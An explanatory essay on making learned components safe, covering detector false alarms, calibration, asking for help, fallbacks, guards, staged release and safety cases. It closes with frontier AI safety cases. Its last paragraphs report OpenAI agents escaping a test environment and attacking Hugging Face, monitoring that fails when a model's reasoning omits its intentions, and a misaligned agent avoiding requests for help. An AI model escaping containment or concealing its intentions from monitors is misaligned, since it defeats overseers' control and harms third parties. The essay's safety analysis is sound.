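Suppose that a detector really does catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of familiar ones, and that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
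| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 54. At ten images a second, the component would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If 1 input in 10 were unfamiliar, about two in three of the same detector's alarms would be correct. At the original rate of unfamiliar inputs, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 familiar input in 1,000 if half its alarms were to be correct.

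The example also overstates how well current detectors perform. At the same false-alarm rate, the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested detected fewer than 40 per cent of unfamiliar images. With that detection rate, at most about one alarm in 126 in the example would be correct.

Still, the detector in the table is useful if responding to an alarm causes little disruption. Only about 1 in 19,000 of the inputs it lets through is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all inputs. A car can't make an emergency stop every two seconds, but it could ease off the accelerator slightly or check the radar more carefully.

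### Calibrated uncertainty and cautious action

How strongly a car should react depends on how likely the danger is, so the component's probabilities have to be calibrated. This means, for example, that predictions given a probability of 90 per cent should be right 90 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction has a similar aim but uses sets of labels. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking needlessly. The car should then brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 1 in 10,000, so the component's probabilities have to be accurate even when they are very low. Checking such low probabilities takes tens of thousands of cases.

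The National Academies report that calibration needs comparatively little data, but the data must closely match conditions after deployment. In the label shift example, the share of images with a pedestrian rises from 10 to 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by six. If the component correctly gave an image a 10 per cent probability of containing a pedestrian in the old cities, it should give such an image 40 per cent in the new one.

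When the component's output is uncertain, the car can often gather more information before it has to decide. In one of the National Academies' examples, the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so the car slows down and moves closer until the system can identify it. At night the car might turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should leave it plenty of room.

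Language models also produce probabilities for each possible next word or answer. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The results agreed with earlier research, which found that models are well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after further training for chat. In both kinds of model, though, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. A developer could therefore use the probabilities to decide which answers to check, without treating them as accurate.

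### Asking for help

A system can also hand a difficult case to a person. Plaut argues that agents should ask for help themselves when they meet something unfamiliar, since nobody can watch every agent all the time. His example is a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered worktops and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data is consistent with both "breaking the vase is fine" and "breaking the vase is bad", so it needs to ask a person.

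His group tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to an expert player, using various detectors to decide when. Handing over when copies disagreed did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Handing over when confidence fell below a threshold did better, and so did handing over with a fixed probability at every step.

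Requesting help with a fixed probability worked because an agent stuck at the wall keeps playing, so it eventually makes a request. The delay doesn't matter in CoinRun, where reaching the wrong place does no harm, but a car that has failed to recognise a child could hit the child before it happens to request help.

Plaut and colleagues have also proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs cannot do.

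Giving language-model agents permission to stop can help limit harm. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as email or banking software. Adding instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Another model gave the scores, and the experiment did not separate the effect of being able to quit from that of being reminded about safety. The instructions are still an easy precaution to add, but they rely on the agent's cooperation, and Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help.

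Human help also has limits. A remote worker gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus, and during the San Francisco power failure too many cars sent requests for help at once.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually a safe response to a fault in a train, but a safe response is less straightforward for a car. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision. This fallback dragged her about six metres and added to her injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels.

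An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a road vehicle that stops smoothly can still cause harm if it is on a railway crossing, in a fast motorway lane or in front of a fire engine. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation and keep it available. A car can wait before a railway crossing until there is room on the far side, so it never has to stop on the tracks. An unmanned aircraft can switch to a conventional guidance program that flies it to a landing site. A hospital can return to its doctors' usual methods if a diagnostic model becomes unreliable, provided the doctors have kept in practice. A software agent that halts halfway through moving a database could damage the data, so it should copy everything before deleting anything.

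Sometimes no acceptable fallback exists. A monitor can then report the problem but can't prevent the harm, so developers should not use the learned component in that setting unless they have much stronger evidence about it.

### Trusting the component or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on this problem. Under the "trustworthiness" perspective, developers train, test and restrict the learned component until they consider it reliable enough to depend on. Under the "dependability" perspective, developers assume it will sometimes fail and rely on guards, such as the radar braking program, to override it. Bloomfield and Rushby see the two as ends of a spectrum, and they prefer guards.

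Guards work best when the safety rule doesn't depend on recognising anything. For example, an AI system may fly an unmanned aircraft freely inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave that block. Engineers can verify both conventional systems without understanding the AI system. They can sometimes redesign a task so that such a rule can be used, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a lane among cars and pedestrians.

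On a city street, a guard may correctly check a vehicle's every planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion, but if it relies on the same camera component as the planner and that component misses a pedestrian, the guard cannot account for that pedestrian in its checks.

A guard that uses only radar avoids this dependence, but it covers few hazards and brakes late and hard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

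The Uber crash in Tempe shows how a simple guard could help. The software lost track of the woman's path because it kept reclassifying her, but the car's radar had registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A guard that responded to any solid object would not have needed to classify her. The car's manufacturer had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while its own software was driving.

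### Two learned systems can miss the same child

If a guard needs learned perception, developers can at least give it different sensors, a different design and different training data from the main system. If the two systems each missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters.

Some scenes are hard for every system, however. Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is hard, for example because of low sun behind a person in pale clothes, and that each system misses 1 person in 10 in such scenes and no one in other scenes. Each still misses 1 in 10,000 overall. But even if the two systems' misses are independent within the hard scenes, both fail together in 1 encounter in 100,000, a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Bloomfield and Rushby note that no feasible amount of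 testing could confirm independence at such low rates.

They therefore give the learned guard a smaller role. Nuclear plants use three layers: a control system for normal operation, a limiting system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that engineers can fully verify. In a car, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A simple emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A learned safety system between the two could change lanes early, in case the object isn't a box. If it fails, the emergency brake can still stop the car, so the middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough for people to accept.

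This is a sensible way to use an unverified component, and much better than relying on it alone. It doesn't solve the whole problem, because the final layer has to cover every serious hazard, and nobody has yet built a conventional guard that does this for city driving. Where the emergency brake can't help, such as at a junction, safety still depends on learned perception.

### Releasing in stages

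Developers can also limit how many people a failure could affect. The manufacturer might first run the camera component in the sixth city without letting it control anything, and compare its answers with what human drivers do. It could then use the component in a few cars with safety drivers on dry summer days, and gradually add more cars, streets and seasons. Bootstrapping gives a statistical rule for how fast to expand.

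Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm it can do, but also provides less evidence of faults. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, and a software update introduces a fault that shows up in 1 encounter in 1,000. If all the cars get the update, the fault will probably appear within the first week. If only 5 per cent get it, they meet 100 buses a week and need about 30 weeks for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, which is longer than most companies would wait for every update.

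Near misses provide evidence sooner than accidents because they are more common. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "safety performance indicators", which measure whether the smaller claims behind a safety argument still hold. For example, if cars should keep at least one metre away from pedestrians, engineers can count how often they come closer. Many violations by one car may mean that it has a dirty sensor, while an increase across the fleet suggests a fault in the design.

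A car can't record that it came too close to somebody it never detected, though. Engineers can find some of these cases by looking for late detections. If the component outputs "clear" until a person is eight metres ahead in an open street, that person was almost certainly visible earlier. Comparing the camera and radar records can reveal other cases. People whom no sensor registered will be missing from every count unless somebody reports them.

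### Retraining and testing again

The National Academies say that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which developers detect unfamiliar inputs, collect and label more of them, retrain the component and adapt the rest of the system. The loop is needed because the world keeps producing new things. For example, a car that has learned to recognise sledges also needs to predict how they move. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime.

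The loop can only use images that have been flagged, so if the detector treats the man with the sledge as an ordinary empty street, his image will never reach the annotators. Developers should therefore also label a random sample of the images that raised no alarm, although rare cases will seldom appear in it.

Retraining can also make a component fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Suppose the old component gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong. The new one may have corrected 60 of the old errors and made 50 new ones. If most of the new errors involve children, the update has made the car more dangerous despite the better score. Developers need to compare the two versions image by image and repeat the tests for each important group.

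Developers also have to check the monitor again after retraining. Retraining changes the network's internal features, so the old distances and thresholds may no longer mean the same thing. Developers also have to recalibrate the probabilities and test every component that uses the output with the new version. Waymo's school bus fault arose this way, when an older software feature used the output of a new prediction method.

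### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that connects these measures to a claim about harm. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For the camera component, developers could base a safety case on the manufacturer's limit of one collision with a missed pedestrian in 10 million kilometres. They would need evidence for each figure behind the requirement they derived from that limit: the component's miss rate, the radar program's success rate and the number of pedestrians per kilometre. They would also have to show that the cars safely stop operating when rain or darkness begins.

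Writing the argument out this way lets the manufacturer see what to monitor. If records from the sixth city show three encounters per kilometre instead of one, the expected number of collisions triples, even though neither the component nor the radar has changed. The manufacturer then has to improve the component or the radar, or restrict where the cars drive.

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea of safety cases for general-purpose models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues on a frontier model (one of the most capable). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

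A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedures. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

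These are good rules, particularly the dissenting report, since people who have spent months on a project are likely to miss flaws in their own argument. But the reviewers all work for the company, and a veto depends on somebody being willing to use it. A safety case for a training run is also unusual because it has to cover a model that will change during the run and may acquire abilities that no earlier version had, whereas an aircraft's safety case describes a finished design.

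In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone. The post describes several layers of protection, which now include training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring them in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

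During training, when OpenAI has least confidence in a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, which is close to the dependability approach. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on its trained behaviour and on controls on the surrounding system. This shift is hard to avoid, because a model that can't access anything is of little use to customers. Evidence about the model's behaviour therefore has to be strongest at release, when the model begins to receive the widest range of unfamiliar requests. Monitoring continues after release, but OpenAI notes that it works less well when a model's written reasoning omits its intentions.
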